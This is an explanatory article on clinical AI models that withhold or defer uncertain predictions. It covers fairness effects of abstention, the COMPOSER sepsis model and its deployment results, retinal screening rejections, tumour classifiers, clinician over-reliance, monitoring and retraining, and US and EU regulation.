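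Later work has had mixed results. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* used a similar approach for liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Combining them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. A related approach was tested in a prospective breast screening study, described in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. An AI tool identified low-risk mammograms that didn't need double reading, which reduced the workload while more cancers were found.

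Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, had less success with ordinary deferral. On 324 chest X-rays, their deferral system was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI model alone. Radiologists were 91.9% accurate on their own and 92.3% accurate when they could see the model's output. Adding a third option, deferring to a radiologist with the AI output shown, raised the system's accuracy to 97.5%, and it deferred 38% of cases.

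That gain is surprisingly large for a small dataset. The researchers also pooled several radiologists' readings into one, and in two larger datasets they simulated the readers who had AI guidance. A version that received only the name of the finding, such as a fracture, did as well as any other. That version sends every fracture question to the same reader, so it can't pick out an unusual patient.

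The best reader can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a pattern from an earlier study of radiology residents. Their performance declined over each workday and partly recovered after the midday break, with less recovery towards the end of the week. The paper exaggerated the decline to tell methods apart, so the size of any benefit in practice is unknown. But a deferral system trained on morning readings could plausibly send too many cases to a tired reader on Friday evening.

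### Which patients the system refuses

Withholding uncertain predictions can widen the gap in accuracy between groups of patients. Suppose a model makes predictions for 900 patients in a large group and 100 in a small one:

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 750 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Unsure and right | 60 | 30 |
| Unsure and wrong | 60 | 10 |
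| Accuracy, all predictions | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy, confident predictions | 96% | 50% |
| Share withheld | 13% | 40% |

Withholding all uncertain predictions raises the system's overall accuracy from 87% to 93%. But it withholds predictions three times as often for patients in the small group as for other patients, and the predictions it still makes for the small group are no better than chance.

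Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found similar effects in five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models abstained more, but in a dataset of face photographs, accuracy fell for the group where the model had been least accurate. In a language task, withholding half the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest.

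One dataset contained chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid and miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. As the model abstained more, accuracy for the worst-performing group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

Networks trained to be similarly accurate in every group before any withholding did much better, and withholding predictions then improved accuracy for all the groups. This training requires developers to know each training patient's group, and it is possible that nobody recorded which patients had one lung.

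*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) raises a legal concern about abstention. Models tend to be more uncertain about people from under-represented groups, so abstention can mean that some people get AI-assisted decisions and others don't. If this split follows a protected characteristic, the difference in treatment matters under discrimination law.

Several methods try to make abstention fairer. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing model's outputs to meet limits on both abstention and differences between groups, using data from patients whose outcomes are unknown. The classifier in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) also withholds predictions that seem unfair and gives the human reviewer the reason. But *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check fairness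 only for broad groups, which can hide problems in smaller ones. For example, a hospital's model could abstain equally often for men and women but still withhold predictions for nearly all patients with one lung.

Withholding predictions more often for a rare group is not necessarily unfair, because a confident wrong answer may harm its members more than a review would. With the costs above, a falsely reassuring prediction for someone with a 30% risk costs 6, while a review costs 0.5. Requiring equal abstention rates would mean issuing unreliable predictions for the rare group or withholding reliable ones for everyone else.

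This argument depends on the review being prompt and good. If patients whose predictions are withheld wait four hours for help while others wait ten minutes, the higher abstention rate does harm them. Comparing groups on missed deteriorations and time to review is therefore more useful than comparing them on abstention rates alone. If the system repeatedly abstains for the same group, the hospital should also collect the data needed to retrain the model.

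### What staff should see instead

Withholding a prediction doesn't have to mean leaving the screen blank. The main options suit different problems:

| Output | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| No number, with the reason | An input is impossible, or the patient meets a known exclusion | Staff may take the missing number as a sign of low risk |
| A number with a warning | Past outcomes show that predictions for similar flagged patients are still useful | Staff may remember the number and forget the warning |
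| An interval | The patient is in-distribution, but refitting the model changes the risk | For an OOD patient, the interval may be far too narrow |
| A request for a further test | One missing or doubtful value could change the decision, and the result will arrive in time | The test may delay care without changing it |
| Referral to a named person | The patient is OOD, or no available test would settle the question | The person may be busy or have no better information |

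If a patient's temperature is recorded as 390 °C, the system should give no prediction and ask for a new measurement. For the one-lung patient, an interval would be misleadingly narrow, since the five copies of Model B gave risks between 98.5% and 99.5%.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* notes that AI alerts interrupt doctors' work and can lead to errors, and that confidence estimates may be hard to use under heavy mental load. A brief reason for the alert, such as "image model unreliable because of previous lung removal", is probably more useful than a novelty score. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding predictions made clinicians more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated.

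Chow's approach can also show whether a further test is worthwhile. Suppose a test adds a loss of 0.1 and the one-lung patient has an 80% chance of a negative result, which would lower the risk to 2%. A positive result would raise it to 81%. Doing nothing after a negative result has an expected loss of 0.40, and raising an alarm after a positive one has an expected loss of 0.19. The expected total is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.46, slightly less than the 0.5 for an immediate review. If waiting for the result added 0.05 or more to the loss, immediate review would be better.

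Language models may not choose well between diagnosing, asking for one more piece of information and deferring to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models these options in 50 synthetic cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The three models did not all choose the same option in 137 of the 200 resulting situations. Even with all the evidence, Qwen asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

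Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's results with those of a version that could only diagnose or abstain. The option to ask questions prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones. A hospital that tests a language model should therefore count unnecessary questions as well as unnecessary refusals.

### When no clinician is free

On a ward with a 5% base rate, a large share of patients could have risks between 2.5% and 50%, and staff may not have time to review them all. When staff are busy, a review has a higher cost because it takes them away from other patients. If that cost rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the review range shrinks to between 4.5% and 10%, so the one-lung patient, with a risk of 17.8%, triggers an alarm instead of a review. Above a cost of 0.95, review never has the lowest expected cost.

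When only a few reviews are possible, they should go to the patients for whom they lower the cost most, who are not necessarily the riskiest. If a review costs 0.5, it lowers the cost by 0.45 compared with the next best option for a patient at 5% risk, but by only 0.05 for a patient at 45%, for whom an alarm is nearly as good. This assumes that someone can still respond to alarms. If the same doctor handles both reviews and alarms, ranking patients by risk makes more sense. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, a study of students at risk of dropping a course, makes the same distinction between abstaining from uncertain decisions and acting on the highest risks within a workload set in advance. Neither ranking is safe for OOD patients, whose predicted risks may be wrong, so the hospital should reserve some review time for them.

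The hospital also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds to a referral. Every referral needs a named person, a time limit and a second person to contact if the first does not respond in time. Until someone responds, the patient should get at least the monitoring they would have had without the model.

The best reviewer for the one-lung patient is a radiologist who can see the surgical history and earlier X-rays. At three in the morning, the ward may have only a junior doctor. Sun and colleagues suggest that AI guidance could help when the clinicians present may not be the right specialists. But here the guidance would include B's unreliable prediction of 99%, so the junior doctor should also see the reason for distrusting it. If neither doctor is available, the system should raise an alarm, because at a risk of 17.8% the expected loss is 0.82 with an alarm and 3.56 without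 one.

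## Results from hospital use, and what to monitor

COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk when a patient's data look unlike its training data. Two emergency departments in San Diego have used it in daily care, so there is some evidence about patient outcomes when a hospital uses a model that can withhold a prediction.

### How COMPOSER decides to refuse

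Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. Every hour, the model passes 40 variables, such as heart rate, lactate and age, through three modules.

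The input module reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each standardized value by

$$f(\delta)=2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha^2\delta/24}}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the number of hours since staff took the measurement and $\alpha$ is a number that the model learns for each variable. If $\alpha$ is 1, a new value has a weight of 1, a day-old value 0.54 and a two-day-old value 0.24. The average of a standardized variable is 0, so this moves old values towards the average. The aim is to account for the age of a result without letting the model learn from how often staff order the test, which varies between hospitals. A small network then compresses the inputs into 40 numbers.

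The conformal module compares these numbers with two reference sets from the training data, one of septic hours and one of non-septic hours. Its novelty score for each set is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the new hour and the set's members. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. COMPOSER converts each score into a conformal p-value and withholds a prediction only if both p-values are 0.05 or lower. A patient with p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 therefore still gets a prediction from the third module, another small network.

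Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (6, 6) lie in the same direction and would get the same score, so a hospital using a detector based on cosine similarity still needs a range check on each raw value.

### Why it refuses far more than 5%

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 encounters from two American health systems. The table shows the share of hours that COMPOSER rejected and the range across the patient groups tested.

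| | Non-septic hours | Septic hours |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

The researchers chose the reference sets by trying different limits on missing data and prediction error and keeping the limits that gave the best F2 score, which gives more weight to detecting sepsis than to avoiding false alarms. If the sets had instead been random samples of ordinary hours, a new ordinary hour would fail the comparison with its own set about 5% of the time, and fail both comparisons less often.

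Selecting the sets in this way makes many ordinary patients look unusual. If 20% of ordinary hours fall outside the limits and the module rejects all of them, along with 5% of the rest, it rejects 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 24% of ordinary hours. So the 0.05 cut-off is not COMPOSER's false-flag rate, and the share of indeterminate hours is not an estimate of how many patients are OOD.

The limit on prediction error also affects which hours COMPOSER refuses. Non-septic hours that the model wrongly scored as high risk are less likely to be in the reference set, so COMPOSER is more likely to refuse new hours like them. The module probably prevents some false alarms by refusing cases that the model tends to get wrong, even if they are familiar.

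Refusing patients with sepsis would be the most serious mistake. In the typical test group, COMPOSER refused every septic hour for only 1.1% of septic patients. Hourly predictions help because COMPOSER may refuse a patient at two o'clock but accept them at three, when the blood results arrive. Repeating the prediction would not help the one-lung patient, because the next X-ray will also show one lung.

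### How much refusal reduces false alarms

At the external hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, 85.5% fewer than the 0.296 from a plain neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. In the emergency department, COMPOSER produced 0.038 per patient-hour, 77.9% fewer than the neural network's 0.172.

The plain network had the same inputs but lacked both the weighting of old measurements and the conformal check, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from withholding predictions. Comparing COMPOSER with a version that always makes a prediction would be a better test.

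The size of the improvement is also hard to reconcile with the share of intensive care alarms that were correct, which barely changed, from 23.0% to 24.3%. If false alarms fell by 85%, correct alarms must have fallen by roughly 84%, yet the researchers compared the models at about the same sensitivity. The two measures may count repeated alarms differently.

A commercial sepsis model already in use at the San Diego hospitals was a more realistic comparison for COMPOSER. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, the false alarm rates were almost the same (0.047 and 0.050), and the commercial model's alarms were correct more often (35.9% compared with 20.8%), though COMPOSER had a higher AUROC.

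Shashikumar and colleagues say it isn't obvious how staff should treat a patient whose result is indeterminate differently from one with a low risk. They suggest separating indeterminate results by the amount of missing data and the underlying risk score, so that a patient with few results might get more blood tests. They did not optimize COMPOSER for general wards, where staff take fewer measurements.

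### The before-and-after study

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when COMPOSER began sending alerts to nurses in the two emergency departments. It compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

After the change, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for severity, other illnesses, season and long-term trends predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The difference is 1.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths. Patients received the full recommended sepsis care in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%.

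However, the death rate before the change was 10.3%, lower than the predicted 11.4%. Comparing the two periods directly gives a fall of only 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 1.1). More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The prediction could be right, because the alerts ran from December to April and winter may bring sicker patients. But the median severity of sepsis was the same in both periods.

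A before-and-after study can show that outcomes improved when the alerts began, but not that the alerts caused the improvement. Both departments started using COMPOSER, so the study had no comparison department without it over the same months. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues report no other improvement programme during the study, but they accept that the launch may have made staff more alert to sepsis.

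Earlier antibiotics could plausibly explain a real effect. In one example from the study, the expected time to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately and 14.5 hours if the nurse did not suspect an infection. But nurses probably called a doctor for the patients who looked most ill, who might have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

The study also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. It tested the alert system as a whole, so it can't show whether the refusals saved any lives.

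### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, extended COMPOSER with a language model that reads clinical notes. If COMPOSER's risk score is above 0.75, the system sends an alert as before. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs such as fever or a cough, and a separate calculator uses these signs to rank 19 conditions by likelihood. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

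"Uncertain" here means the score is close to the threshold. The language model does not process cases that COMPOSER rejects as unfamiliar, so this extension does not address how to handle them.

In past records, adding the language model raised the share of alerts that were correct from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity stayed almost the same (72.9% and 72.1%). The system then ran on 754 new encounters in silent mode, where staff did not see the alerts. In this test, the share rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, and sensitivity was 70.8% with and without the language model.

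The researchers counted false alarms in a way that makes these figures look better than they should. For a patient with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but for a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. An alert for a patient without sepsis could therefore go uncounted if sepsis ranked third. Two doctors who co-wrote the study also reviewed 50 of the counted false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so some of those alerts might still have been useful.

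### When refusing has a cost for the patient

Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening programmes look for early signs of this in photographs of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used a Google screening model at 11 clinics in Thailand. The model rejected photographs below a set quality, and the clinics often could not produce ones that were good enough.

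According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses often worked in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and they spent time retaking or editing the images.

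Specialists were also scarce. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes, 200 retinal specialists and a target of screening 60% of patients a year. If the model gave no result for a fifth of the patients screened, each specialist would get about 2,700 extra referrals a year.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team stopped automatically referring patients whose images the model rejected. Instead, eye specialists reviewed those images together with the patient's records. This avoided some unnecessary trips without making the model accept worse images.

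A model can also reject too few cases. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* evaluated an Indian programme in which human graders could not assess 50 of 686 eyes, while the AI rejected only four. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens, and the AI rejected none of the 21. These patients needed an eye doctor even if the AI found no damage to the retina.

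Published accuracy figures often leave out refusals. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies had excluded images that the AI could not grade. Suppose a model detects 95% of disease in the patients it accepts and refuses 20% of patients. If only half of the refused patients see a specialist, who detects all disease in that half, the programme detects 86% of disease (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%). A hospital should calculate this figure as well as the model's accuracy.

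### When "no match" is a result

Brain tumour laboratories have for years told doctors when a classifier finds no valid match for a tumour. The best-known classifier, from Heidelberg, uses DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between types of tumour. It compares a tumour's pattern with 82 tumour classes and 9 classes of non-tumour tissue. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* explains that the 91 scores add up to 1 and that a valid match needs a score of at least 0.9. The standard report omits scores below 0.3. With so many classes, an unfamiliar tumour can score low on all of them, which is impossible in a yes-or-no model because one of the two scores is always at least 0.5.

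In *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, 78% of 240 childhood tumours scored at least 0.84, a lower threshold that some laboratories use. Another 17% scored between 0.3 and 0.84, and the remaining 5% scored below 0.3 and had no match. In *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches*, a study of 232 small biopsies, a higher share (9.5%) scored below 0.3.

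A tumour can have no match because it belongs to a class that the classifier doesn't know or because the sample is poor. In *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, 69 of 1,481 tumours had no match (a score below 0.3), and their samples tended to contain a smaller proportion of tumour cells. Patients with these tumours waited longer for a treatment decision. Among patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, those with no match also started follow-up treatment later and had worse survival. The missing result may have caused some of the delay, but these tumours could also have been harder to diagnose by any method.

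These results come from version 11 of the classifier. *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*, a December 2025 review, says that the current version includes many thousands more tumours than the original's roughly 2,800, which should leave fewer tumours without a match.

However, flagging low-confidence predictions does not catch every unfamiliar tumour. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) collected 33 clinical samples of tumours outside the training data. A classifier gave 14 of them a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted 42% of the samples.

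Their detector, published as a preprint in October 2026, finds the main direction of each tumour class in a network's internal representation and flags samples that don't align with any of them. Applied to a network trained on sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue), it separated brain tumours from sarcomas with an AUROC of 0.976. A threshold that caught 95% of the brain tumours also flagged about 7% of ordinary sarcomas. On the 33 clinical samples, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.98.

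The nearest-neighbour score did almost as well on the brain tumours, at 0.974, so the new formula may matter less than having a separate novelty check. Alom and colleagues report that the samples their detector accepted as familiar came from tumours closely related to known classes. Some of their figures conflict. For example, the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance is 0.607 in the text but 0.910 in a table. Other laboratories need to repeat the test on more samples before relying on it.

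### How clinicians respond to flags and refusals

There is much less evidence about how clinicians respond to novelty warnings than about how well detectors work. Shashikumar and colleagues cite one experiment in which a message about an outlier helped users notice and correct a model's mistakes. In the selective prediction experiment described earlier, however, clinicians left more patients untreated when the system withheld its prediction.

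Showing clinicians a model's certainty has also had mixed effects. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only two studies of this. In one, clinicians made better diagnoses overall when they could see the AI's certainty, but did worse when the AI was highly certain. In the other, when the AI was uncertain, explaining its advice helped experts but not non-experts. Junior doctors may therefore need a clear instruction more than a detailed explanation.

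Clinicians often follow wrong advice when no warning accompanies it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The researchers first gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures may not apply to routine practice.

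Doctors can also follow a wrong AI estimate when they have categorized the case correctly themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

Newer language models give better advice on average, but physicians still follow some of their wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time.

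These results suggest that a hospital should be careful about showing B's 99% to the doctor who reviews the one-lung patient. The doctor could first examine the patient and record an opinion, then see both models' predictions and the reason for distrusting B. None of these experiments tested this sequence with novelty warnings, so the hospital would need to check that the sequence helps and does not delay urgent care.

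Too many warnings cause alarm fatigue, in which staff begin to ignore alerts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes over-reliance in ten of them but also reports clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing an AI make mistakes. In San Diego, nurses received an average of only 1.65 sepsis alerts each per month and closed about 6% without giving a reason.

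If COMPOSER interrupted staff every time it refused a prediction, a 20-bed intensive-care unit with a refusal rate of 25% would get five warnings an hour, or 120 a day. A better design would show "indeterminate" in the record and interrupt staff only if the result persists, the patient gets worse or the reason for the refusal requires action.

### What to record

The hospital should record every prediction, including those the system withholds. Without that record, nobody can later check whether withholding a prediction was right.

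| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, site, scanner or laboratory, and model version | Find changes that begin in one place or after an update |
| Each source's prediction, novelty score and p-value, and the combined prediction | Find out which source caused a change |
| Reason for the flag and any missing inputs | Separate data faults from unusual patients |
| What staff saw, who took the case and when they responded | Find refusals that nobody answered |
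| Treatment and outcome | Check the predictions for flagged and unflagged patients |

For the one-lung patient, staff would complete the record with the radiologist's finding and whether the patient deteriorated within 24 hours.

### Watching the flag rate

A weekly flag rate can reveal sudden faults. Suppose a hospital scores 200 patients a week and normally flags 5% of them. It should expect 10 flags a week with a standard deviation of 3.1, so 20 or more would be over three standard deviations above the mean. A week with no flags may mean that the detector has stopped working.

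Weekly counts are worse at detecting gradual changes. If the true flag rate rises to 8%, a given week has only about an 18% chance of reaching the limit of 20 flags. Over four weeks, the hospital would normally expect 40 flags, and the corresponding limit is 59. At a rate of 8%, the four-week count has about a 76% chance of reaching that limit. The hospital should therefore monitor both weekly and four-week counts.

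It should also break down the counts by site and patient group. If 10 of the 200 patients come from a new clinic and the detector flags half of them, the weekly total rises only to about 14 or 15. The overall rate would look normal even though many of the clinic's patients differ from those in the model's training data.

The hospital also needs outcome data to detect shifts that leave the inputs unchanged. At 200 patients a week and a 5% flag rate, it would flag about 520 patients a year. If 8% of them deteriorated, the roughly 42 events would be enough for a rough comparison of predicted and observed risks among all flagged patients, but not for a group as rare as people with one lung.

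Treatment also makes outcomes harder to interpret. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of deterioration for each of 100 patients, and its alerts lead to treatment that prevents 10 of the 40 expected deteriorations. The observed rate is then 30%, so the model seems to overestimate the risk. If developers lowered its predictions to match, some future patients might not get an alert that would have helped them. Hospitals therefore need to record which patients had an alert and what staff did next.

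### When to retrain

Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that a hospital could use weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate results to trigger a planned change to the model, such as further training on local patients. But if the rate rises, the hospital should first investigate why. For example, if a laboratory changes the unit of a test, half the patients may be flagged as OOD overnight, and the solution is to convert the unit.

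If the data are correct and the patients really are different, the hospital should compare their outcomes with the predictions. Suppose it has 100 newly flagged patients, each with a 10% predicted risk of deteriorating. If the predictions are right, about 10 should deteriorate, and the chance that 19 or more will is below 1%. A count that high would be a good reason to stop using the predictions for this group and start preparing to retrain the model.

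Retraining requires enough patients with known outcomes. Adding the new patients only to the detector's reference set would stop the flags without improving any predictions. After retraining, the hospital should recalibrate the detector, repeat the tests on withheld groups and run the new version in silent mode before staff use it.

### US and EU rules

In 2020, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that American and European regulators focused mainly on accuracy when approving medical AI and did not explicitly require evidence that it improved patient outcomes. Shashikumar and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers both false positives and false negatives when it weighs the benefits and risks of medical software. A model can reduce both by withholding predictions for difficult cases, so its developers should report how many patients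 receive no prediction and what happens to them.

Under a US law passed in 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes how a manufacturer will modify a device and test the changes. The manufacturer does not need a new application for modifications that follow the plan. A plan for a clinical model could specify the flag rate that starts an investigation and the tests that a retrained version must pass.

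The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies medical AI as high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment. It requires such systems to log events automatically and allow human oversight, and it mentions the danger of relying too much on their output. Both manufacturers and the organizations that use these systems must monitor them after sale. The duties for high-risk systems start later than other parts of the Act, so a hospital needs to check the current dates and amendments. Neither the US law nor the EU Act sets a flag rate, so the hospital and the manufacturer must choose one and justify it.
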